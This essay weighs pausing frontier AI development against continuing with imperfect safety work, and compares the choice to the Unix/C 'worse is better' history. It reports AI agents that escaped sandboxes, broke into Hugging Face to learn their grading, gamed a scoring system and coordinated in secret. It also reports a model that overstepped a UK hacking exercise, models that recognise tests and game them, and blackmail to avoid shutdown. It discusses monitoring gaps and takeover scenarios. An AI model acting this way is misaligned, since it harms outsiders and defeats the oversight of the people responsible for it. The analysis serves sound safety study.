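# Pausing frontier AI development or continuing with imperfect safety work

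## What is being decided, and where safety work stands

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do this work. Some researchers, campaigners and, more recently, company heads argue that these companies should halt or slow it until safety work catches up. Others would continue with safety measures they know are incomplete. The danger at issue is catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. The safety work is mainly alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

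People who want to continue often share the worry. They expect large benefits from AI, in medicine for example, and doubt that a halt by some developers would stop the rest. Some also cite the history of software, where the simple and flawed designs of Unix and C spread and improved while more careful designs arrived too late.

### From training to release

Development begins with training, in which software adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model predicts text well. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The resulting model can work as an agent, using tools and taking many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The developer tests the model for useful and dangerous skills, staff use it inside the company, and customers may eventually get access.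 These stages overlap, and some models never reach customers. In mid-July 2026, the most capable system covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was Model 2, which the company kept for internal use.

A halt or slowdown could come at any of these points. A company can stop a training run or stretch it out. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026 (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A company can also hold a model back because of test results, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Internal use is harder for outsiders to see. Anthropic describes a review that a model must pass before staff can use it, but researchers Alan Chan and Sam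 Manning warned in an interview that companies often run models internally without the safeguards in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

A pause that only stops companies from releasing models, the step the public notices, would let all earlier development continue. This matters more than it did a few years ago because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. A company that withholds a model from customers but uses it for AI research gives up revenue but may slow down very little.

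### Pause, conditional pause and pacing

A pause is a halt to training or developing AI systems above a stated level, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. For example, a public letter in 2023 asked all AI laboratories for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

A conditional pause is a promise to stop if a named danger appears before the matching safeguard is ready. For example, a company might promise to stop training stronger models if tests show that its newest model could help a novice make a biological weapon and the company cannot yet block such help.

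Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. For example, companies might agree to spend several months aligning and checking each model before they train a stronger one. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), states in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that training and technical progress would continue under pacing as he uses the term.

A pause, a conditional pause and pacing can each fail in a different way, though people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. A pause takes effect whether or not anyone has found a danger, so its drawbacks begin at once. A conditional pause has almost no drawbacks until something triggers it, but it protects people only if the tests catch the danger and the company then keeps its word. The company can also rewrite its promise. According to a list by the critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic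 Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Pacing requires an agreed way to measure how fast capabilities are growing, and the evidence from late 2026 suggests that this is difficult even with access to a company's internal data.

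### What imperfect safety work consists of

In practice the phrase covers training that shapes a model's behaviour, testing before release, and monitoring in use.

Developers shape behaviour by rewarding some kinds of answer over others and by training models on descriptions of how they should act, but it is difficult to know what a model has learned from this. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests. Companies also make mistakes, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. In one, the company exposed its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to grading pressure. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intent. If its appearance affects the score, training can produce models that write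 innocent-looking reasoning whatever they go on to do. In another, Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

Testing has a different weakness. Models sometimes recognise a test and may behave better in it than they would elsewhere, so a good result is ambiguous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has raised this problem more than once. In March 2026 it warned that test awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment results for the model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Some tests have also become too easy. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security writer's reading of that report, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models score so near the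 top that the tests can no longer show which is stronger.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows how hard it can be to interpret a good safety result. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the newer models noticed they were being tested. The scores alone cannot show whether safety work is succeeding or the tests are becoming less informative as models improve.

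Once a model is in use, companies rely on automated filters that block dangerous requests and on reviews of what the model did. Both can miss problems. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its filters had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. The company also searched its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of records that should have been included. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found those records and a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring about the number of incidents but less so about how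 quickly they are detected, since the company learned of the January break-in some seven months late. Searching past transcripts also cannot prevent the incidents it finds.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The best-known failure of 2026 happened at OpenAI in July. The company was testing how well several models could hack, running them as agents in separate closed-off environments. The agents got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they did so to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

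METR's investigators found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), although early accounts had suggested only one or two. They also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had a general way of cheating on the test within four hours, then worked for days on getting the scoring system to accept it.

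Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. He and others were alarmed that so many agents had worked together for days against a target unrelated to their task. He argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

People disagree about how much the incident reveals about alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the AI safety community has largely treated such cases as a crisis for alignment, and they look for a middle position between that community and cybersecurity specialists. The disagreement matters for whether to pause. If the main fault was weak containment, companies can build better barriers while development continues. If training itself produced agents that pursue a score by any available means, stronger models trained the same way will probably do so more successfully, which is a reason to wait until somebody can fix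 the training. Both explanations could be true, and the evidence from July fits both.

### How low the risk was, and how fast that could change

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. It expects the misalignment it does know about to do little harm, and says its safeguards would probably contain much of the remaining risk.

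In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic had the rating right, mainly because of the limits on what its models could do, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and they considered the report "far from adequate" for doing so with confidence. They were also not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light. It drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

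METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May on the risk that Anthropic's models might automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low but judged the company's evidence inadequate to show this. Part of that evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other signs that the model could not do the work. In both cases, the outside evaluator was reassured largely by what the models could not yet do, and that reassurance will no longer hold as they improve.

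METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing.

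Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, twelve months bring the progress that used to take almost twenty-three. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

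Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The public version of Anthropic's own report had also been more reassuring in August than the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two in the public version, but conceded in the private one that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the longer study, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

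The October and November findings are more worrying together than either is alone. If, for illustration, models at the old pace were two years away from being able to do catastrophic harm, at 1.9 times that pace they would get there in under thirteen months. Alignment research would have to speed up by the same factor to keep up. It may do so, since AI can help with that work too, but METR measured only the growth of capabilities.

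### Four questions to ask of any proposal

"Pause or continue?" is too coarse a question to answer as it stands. The same four questions apply to each case that follows.

- What stops, and who stops it? One company delaying a release, several companies slowing their training and a group of governments banning a class of systems are very different acts, even if newspapers call all of them a pause.
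- What do people do with the time? Delay by itself makes no model safer. It helps if researchers use the months to understand models better, build safeguards or write rules, and if they have the models, money and access to do it.
- Do others fill the gap? When one developer holds back, the work may shift to other companies or countries. This is displacement, and at worst it hands the lead to developers who take less care.
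- What does waiting cost? Some costs are benefits that come too late: Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. Another possible cost is an overhang, a stock of unused chips, data or methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump when it ends.

Whether a pause is better than continuing depends on all four answers, and a bad answer to one can outweigh good answers to the others. If a single careful company stops for a year, it achieves little if its rivals reach the same capabilities when they would have anyway. If every developer stops, the year is still wasted if nobody has a plan for the research. Even a well-used pause that everyone observes may do more harm than good if the risk it removes is small and the medical treatments it delays would have saved many people.

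## Unix and C against Lisp: the origin of "worse is better"

The software precedent comes from Richard Gabriel, a programmer whose company sold Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers. In 1989, when the Lisp business was struggling, someone asked him why people preferred the programming language C and the operating system Unix. He joked that "worse is better", then developed the joke into an argument for a conference talk in March 1990. The best-known part of the talk is *The Rise of Worse is Better*, a short essay comparing two schools of software design.

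Gabriel came from the school he calls "the right thing", which he associates with MIT, Stanford and Lisp. He calls the other school "worse is better", or the New Jersey approach, after the state where Unix and C began.

### What each school puts first

Both schools value simplicity, correctness, consistency and completeness. Both distinguish a simple interface, the part that users and other programmers deal with, from a simple implementation, the code behind it. They differ over what to give up when these aims conflict.

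| Quality | The right thing | Worse is better |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | A simple interface matters more than a simple implementation | A simple implementation matters more than a simple interface, and simplicity matters most of all |
| Correctness | Errors are not allowed | It is slightly better to be simple than correct |
| Consistency | As important as correctness, and worth a small loss of simplicity or completeness | Can give way to simplicity, though dropping rare cases is better |
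| Completeness | The design must cover all reasonably expected cases | The design should cover them, but not if this complicates the implementation |

A right-thing designer will therefore write complicated code to spare the user trouble, while a New Jersey designer keeps the code simple and leaves the user to handle some awkward cases. Gabriel admits that he deliberately caricatured "worse is better" to make it look like an obviously bad philosophy before he defended it.

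### The interrupted system call

Gabriel illustrates the difference with a conversation between a programmer from MIT and one from Berkeley who worked on Unix. They were discussing what an operating system should do when something interrupts a job.

Suppose a program asks the operating system to read a large file, and the user interrupts it halfway through. The system has to save the program's state so that the program can resume later. Usually it needs to save little more than the program counter, which records the instruction the program has reached. That isn't enough here, because the program has issued a single instruction but the operating system is partway through a long routine and has half-filled buffers of its own.

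The MIT programmer wanted the system to back out of the routine and reset the program counter to the instruction that had called it. On resuming, the program would make the same request again, and its author would never have to think about interruptions. In Unix, the routine always finishes, but it sometimes returns an error code when it has not done the job. The program must check for this code and retry if it appears. The Berkeley programmer thought this was the right trade-off, because the MIT solution was too complicated and programmers could easily add the check. The MIT programmer replied that Unix had a simple implementation only because it had a complex interface.

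The two designs give the extra work to different people. *Worse is Better is Worse*, which Gabriel wrote under the pseudonym Bourbaki to attack his own essay, puts the MIT solution at about a hundred pages of assembly language, which is code close to the machine's own instructions. A few specialists would have to write those pages once. The Unix solution needs almost no code in the operating system, but everyone who writes a program for Unix has to remember the check. If a thousand programs each make fifty such calls, somebody can forget the check in fifty thousand places. The mistake usually hurts someone other than the designer or the programmer. Bourbaki's example is a user who interrupts a Unix program, resumes it and sees it crash.

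### How the simpler design spreads

Gabriel's explanation of why Unix and C won has five steps:

1. The designers keep the implementation simple. This makes it easy to write a decent C compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, and to move Unix to a new type of computer.
2. Simple software needs few resources. Half of all computers are smaller or slower than the median, and Unix and C run well on those too.
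3. Unix and C offer 50% to 80% of what people want. If people find this good enough, the software spreads "like a virus", and programs built on it can run wherever it does.
4. Users get used to the flaws. Programmers learn to give up some safety and convenience in return for speed.
5. The large number of users creates pressure for improvement, which brings the software close to the right thing. Gabriel points out that Lisp compilers were about as good as C compilers in 1987, but many more experts wanted to improve the ones for C.

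Meanwhile, he argues, the right thing arrives late or runs badly. In one scenario, designers build a large system with nearly everything people want, but the last 20% takes 80% of the effort and the system needs expensive hardware. In the other, they spend a very long time on a small, elegant design that hardly anyone can make run fast. Gabriel had two dialects of Lisp in mind, Common Lisp for the large system and Scheme for the elegant one.

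He concludes that designers should release half of the right thing first, let it spread, and then improve it to 90%.

Gabriel calls the New Jersey approach better for software, mostly because such software spreads and attracts people who improve it. He does not say that its flaws are harmless or that Unix handled the interrupted call well. He also says the first version has to be "basically good", a condition that people who repeat the slogan tend to leave out. He writes that it would be wrong to conclude that C is the right language for AI software, because there the half-solution is not basically right. He was writing about programming languages, but the condition also matters for anyone who applies his argument to AI safety.

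### Gabriel's arguments against himself

Gabriel was uneasy about the essay's success. In the winter of 1991–92 he attacked it under the pseudonym "Nickieben Bourbaki", supposedly a childhood friend who wanted to correct him. Several of Bourbaki's nine objections amount to the claim that the contest between the two schools never took place.

Early Unix ran on the PDP-11, a cheap computer whose main alternative operating system was, in Bourbaki's view, far worse. The better operating systems ran on the PDP-10, a much more expensive machine that sold to different customers. When the Vax replaced the PDP-11, Unix moved with it, and the Vax still cost only a fifth as much as a PDP-10. Bourbaki argues that people bought these computers for other reasons and got Unix along with them, and that Unix was the best system available on those machines. Bourbaki also denies that anyone ever followed "worse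 is better" as a philosophy or set out to be worse, though some programmers work within tight limits and others barely design at all.

If cheap hardware explains the success of Unix, a more careful system might have spread just as far on the same machines, which weakens the precedent more than Gabriel's admirers usually allow. The original essay has a partial answer, since simple software is easier to fit onto a cheap machine and to move to the next one. But cheap hardware and simple design came together in this single historical case, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

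Bourbaki objects even more strongly to the advice, which he calls "corrosive". He writes that designers often have to compromise but should never aim for less than the best.

Later in 1992 Gabriel replied to Bourbaki under his own name. In *Is Worse Really Better?* he described his argument as an evolutionary one, in which a system that occupies a large territory and shapes its surroundings before rivals arrive has an advantage. He applied it to C++, an extension of C, and expected C++ to defeat languages he considered much better. He found it "chilling" that the future might belong to "the worst of our fruits".

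Gabriel was still undecided in 2000, when he wrote two position papers for the same conference panel, both with titles beginning *Back to the Future*. In the paper against worse is better, he complains that "the good drives out the excellent". His example is NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, which used Lisp software that controllers could repair from Earth in flight. According to Gabriel, a NASA panel chose the software for an award, but a senior official refused to allow the award unless the team rewrote the code in C. If Gabriel is right about the official's motives, people were by then defending C because it was the standard, even where Lisp had already worked.

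The paper in favour appeared about a month later (2000), but it made a different argument, which gave little support to releasing software early. Gabriel now praised low-level languages such as C because they let programmers attend to small details, and he thought their difficulty was not a bad thing, since "there is merit in going slowly".

### The cost of C's memory errors

C leaves memory safety checks to the programmer, much as Unix leaves the programmer to check for an interrupted call. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), which the US cybersecurity agency published with partners in five countries, compares one kind of memory error to asking for item 11 from a list of ten. Many languages refuse such a request automatically. A C program may instead read or overwrite whatever lies next in memory, which attackers can use to steal data or run their own code. Another memory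 error is use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up.

Engineers knew about such dangers early. According to *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), a security analysis funded by the US Air Force described related attacks in 1972. In 1988, two years before Gabriel's talk, the Morris worm used a memory error to break into machines across the internet. Lord, in *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, blames unsafe memory handling for a major internet outage that year.

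More recent figures come from companies that maintain large amounts of C and C++. CISA reports that about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft catalogued from 2006 to 2018 were memory errors. *Memory safety* reports about the same share for 912 serious security bugs that the Chromium browser project had found since 2015. At Mozilla, which makes Firefox, 32 of 34 serious bugs were memory errors. Lord cites a Google count in which memory errors made up 39 of the 58 flaws that attackers exploited in 2021 before the software's makers knew about them.

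These numbers do not show that the world should have waited for something safer, because they leave out what people gained from Unix and C in the meantime. The wait would also have been long. Lord writes that until recently no language combined the speed of C with built-in memory safety. Rust, the main language that now does, reached version 1.0 in 2015, twenty-five years after Gabriel's talk.

### Whether anyone repaired the flaw

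Gabriel predicted that pressure from users would bring the software close to the right thing. People tried to do this for memory safety. The maintainers of C added safer versions of some risky functions. From the late 1990s, operating systems gained defences such as marking areas of memory as data, so that the computer would not run an attacker's code from them, and moving parts of a program to unpredictable addresses. Attackers got round the first by combining pieces of code already in the program, and the second by making programs reveal the addresses. Companies also trained their programmers and built tools that feed software random input until it fails.

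These measures made attacks harder but did not remove the underlying fault. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) reports that memory errors had made up almost the same proportion of vulnerabilities for over a decade. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that in more than twenty years of such defences, each helped in some settings but none eliminated the problem.

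One reason may lie in Gabriel's own account. He expected pressure to increase the software's functionality, which users notice, but thought those users would have learned to put up with flaws. A missing memory check causes no visible trouble until somebody exploits it, and CISA notes that customers then bear much of the burden through constant updates and emergency responses. Users' tolerance of flaws helped C spread, and it probably also weakened demand for a repair.

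In the 2023 guidance, agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand urged software makers to publish plans for moving to memory-safe languages. CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) went further and called it "dangerous" to start new products for critical infrastructure in C or C++ where safer languages were readily available. The advice is not binding. It also does not require companies to discard their existing code, as the NSA (2025) repeated in further guidance issued with CISA that June.

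The best evidence that a repair can work comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Around 2019 the Android team began writing new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of memory errors also fell, so their share did not shrink just because other flaws became more common. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share was below 20% by November 2025.

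This worked without a complete rewrite because old code gets safer as people find and fix its flaws. If a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average, the fraction still present after *t* years is e^(−*t*/2.5). After five years that is e^(−2), or about 14%, so the code is roughly 7.4 times safer per line than when it was new. Google gives a range of 3.4 to 7.4 times, depending on the data. Gabriel was partly right about later improvement, since individual C programs get better with age. But C was so popular that programmers kept adding new unsafe code, and the total number of flaws stayed high until they switched languages.

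Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure is uncertain because the code is young and the estimate rests on a single flaw in about five million lines, which the team caught before release. But even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, it would still be far below the rate for C and C++. The team also had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust code. In this case, the safer language also made development faster, at least once it was mature.

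Rust can have memory errors too. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes errors in the language's core and standard libraries, some of which ordinary "safe" code could trigger. Much old C also remains in use, and Okhravi and colleagues explain that its size, along with performance and certification requirements, long made it impractical to rewrite it all. They are testing tools for a US defence research programme that aims to automate the translation of C into Rust. Google has already used AI to replace giflib, a C image-processing library, with a Rust version that runs as fast, though engineers still had to oversee the work, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

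## Does the software argument hold for AI safety?

People who want AI development to continue sometimes reason about safety much as Gabriel reasoned about software, though nobody seems to have published the whole argument in his terms. A reconstruction could run as follows:

1. A developer who waits for a complete safety method does not set the standard. The developers who release systems do.
2. What ships first spreads, because other developers copy methods that already exist, work tolerably well and cost little.
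3. People find the flaws in use, and developers repair them.
4. Therefore partial safety that most developers adopt now lowers risk more than full safety that arrives late and that few adopt.

Several writers defend parts of the software argument. Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), argues that safety work cannot wait for a later breakthrough, because developers have to build the foundations first. For example, finding a flaw in a program is little use without a trustworthy way to send out the repair. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* predicts that alignment research would stall during a pause, since researchers would have no new systems to test their theories on. Both points favour gradual deployment, in which developers release stronger systems in small steps, so that each release exposes faults while they can still do only limited harm.

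### The alignment tax

Whether a safety method spreads depends partly on what it costs the developer who adopts it. Researchers call this cost the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a loss of general performance:

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

Here Φ is the score on a broad set of tests. If a model scores 80 before safety training and 77 afterwards, the tax is 3 points.

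*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several attempts to measure how much alignment training reduces a model's other abilities. Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions. Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and greater safety came with a greater loss of general ability. Merging models reduced the loss but did not remove it.

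The survey's definition treats the loss as inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against assuming this, because the results depend on how researchers train and test the models. Some methods do seem to require little extra work and cause little loss. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one that adds artificial text to a model's training data, needs no new algorithm and only marginally affects general ability. The paper predicts that developers will favour methods that are easy to implement and reduce performance only slightly, much as Gabriel expected simple software to spread.

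Test scores don't measure every burden of safety work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the tax as the extra computing power and time that slow development. An extra month of testing may not change a model's score, but a rival can use that month to release first.

Companies have a commercial reason to do some safety work. AEI's *AI Has Been a Race to the Bottom Towards Alignment* points out that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google became more aligned during 2025 while the companies were competing, though xAI was the exception. One likely reason is that customers dislike models that lie about their work. Barak expects that as models act more independently, they will need to be safe to be useful, but he thinks markets adapt too slowly for anyone to rely on this.

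### An example with ten developers

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%.

Now suppose there are two safety measures. A cheap one halves a developer's risk, and nine developers adopt it. An expensive one removes 95% of the risk, but only two developers will pay for it. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 24% with the cheap measure (1 − 0.975^9 × 0.95) and 34% with the expensive one (1 − 0.9975^2 × 0.95^8).

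| Measure | Developers who adopt it | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% |
| Halves the risk | Nine | 24% |
| Removes 95% of the risk | Two | 34% |
| Removes 95% of the risk | Five | 24% |
| Removes 95% of the risk | All ten | 2.5% |

The weaker measure reduces risk more because more developers use it, which illustrates the software argument. But the expensive measure would reduce risk by the same amount if only five developers used it, and if a law required all ten to use it, the risk would fall to 2.5%. Many supporters of a pause want such a rule, so a comparison that assumes voluntary adoption leaves out their main proposal.

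The ranking also depends on whether the cheap measure keeps working on stronger systems. If it has no effect on the next generation, the risk from that generation is 40%, compared with 34% under the expensive measure. The cheap measure does worse than the expensive one if it removes less than about a fifth of each adopter's risk.

If the cheaper measure works on one generation and then fails, the total risk over two generations is 55%, slightly lower than the 56% with the expensive measure. Over three generations, the cheaper measure is worse, at 73% against 71%. If stronger systems are also more dangerous, so that each developer's basic risk doubles to 10% in the second generation, the cheaper measure is already worse after two generations, at 74% against 72%.

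All these inputs are invented. Real developers also use similar methods, so their failures would probably not be independent.

### Repairing flaws after release

A Unix user whose program crashed could start it again. Many AI faults can also be fixed after they appear, since a company can retrain a model or stop offering it. But no one can learn from a catastrophe and try again if it kills most people or permanently ends human control. Fixing faults after release therefore protects people only if those faults first appear as small harms. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run their own copy.

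Even when a flaw can be fixed, the fix can take a long time. Barak gives the example of MD5, which programs used to check that nobody had altered a file. Experts knew of weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years for deaths per kilometre travelled to fall roughly a hundredfold. Airlines could also measure success simply, by whether passengers landed safely. AI can go wrong in far more ways, and Barak expects it to change much faster than aircraft did.

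### Who pays for a failure

Gabriel relied on users to demand improvements, but a developer that releases an unsafe AI system may harm people who never used it.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, but the company responsible could lose at most its own value of $1 trillion. A measure that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 2.5% is worth $250 billion to the world but only $25 billion to the company. If the measure would cost $100 billion in lost sales, the company has a financial reason to refuse it. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* predicts this sort of negligence with any technology that can seriously harm outsiders, unless governments regulate it.

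Fear of dying in a catastrophe may not be enough to make the heads of AI companies careful. An executive who believes that a rival will run the same risk anyway may see little gain in holding back alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that developers in the race between the United States and China are already keeping the alignment tax as low as they can, and it cites the closure of safety teams at major laboratories as evidence.

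The premise that the first product to ship will spread also doesn't imply that the product is safe. If partial safety measures add any expense or delay, then by the same logic that favours partial safety over full safety, a developer with no safety measures could outcompete developers with either.

Competition selects for some kinds of safety. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions or deletes their files, and they can switch to another. But they cannot see whether a model would try to seize power if it had the chance, so they cannot reward a company for preventing this. The improvements of 2025 are good evidence about visible faults but much weaker evidence about rare and catastrophic ones.

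### Is partial alignment any use against a superintelligence?

The reconstructed argument also assumes that a partly safe system is at least partly good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute this for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that alignment need not be perfect. But they argue that an AI could behave well 95% of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a good outcome for humanity.

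Their main concern is the difference between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough that a mistake cannot be undone. Researchers can learn a great deal about the weak systems, but they would have to anticipate every important way the powerful ones differ. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions until the spacecraft reaches the atmosphere.

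In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger defends the book with the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. His army grows slowly, but eventually he can stage a coup. Tests of his loyalty before then are poor evidence of what he will do afterwards. If his superiors somehow train him to stop thinking about coups while he is weak, the training still has to hold when he is strong. An AI also changes as it grows more capable, and it finds options that nobody considered during training.

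The philosopher William MacAskill, whose criticism of the book prompted that reply, thinks this skips the most important period. In his view, people would first align or control an AI slightly below human level, then use its help to align a slightly better one, and so on, so they would not have to align a superintelligence on their own. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), similarly argues that if AI progresses continuously, people will have more than one attempt. She considers a sudden jump in ability essential to Yudkowsky and Soares's case. They deny that their case depends on such a jump, and their book's story of disaster involves AI not far beyond human level.

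*Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, offers evidence for the step-by-step view. Leike reports that simple changes to training had large effects during 2025. In tests where a model may blackmail people to avoid being shut down, such behaviour fell to almost nothing from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. He thinks researchers don't need to align a superintelligence directly, but need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer for *No, alignment isn't solved* that basic methods for supervising models smarter than their supervisors had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

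Later events make this evidence less comforting. Claude Mythos 5 came after those improvements and still went beyond its exercise in the British hacking test. Leike also says alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. He expects that many current methods won't work in the same way once researchers can't do this. That is the case in the ten-developer example where the cheap measure stops working on stronger systems.

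Bensinger doubts that AI assistants will close the gap, because he thinks an assistant too weak to be dangerous will probably also be too weak to solve the problem, and may be confidently wrong about it. A commenter on Leike's post argues that human scientists catch one another's errors partly because they make different ones, whereas a thousand copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots.

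MacAskill replies that even if current work is insufficient by itself, it doesn't follow that only a worldwide halt can make a difference. He puts the risk from AI at roughly 1% to 10%, depending on the definition, and wants to pursue many partial measures at once, including ways to slow development later. Another participant in the discussion asks why anyone should be confident that such measures will be enough. Neither side can settle this with tests on present models, because they disagree about how much can be learned from those tests about stronger models.

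Gradual progress gives people a better chance only if they have time to act on what each step reveals. MacAskill's own best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will take one. The steps might be as small as before, but developers would have a third to a fifth of the time to study each one. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues, with moderate confidence, that even smooth progress ends badly without perfect safeguards.

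### Could safety measures make the eventual failure worse?

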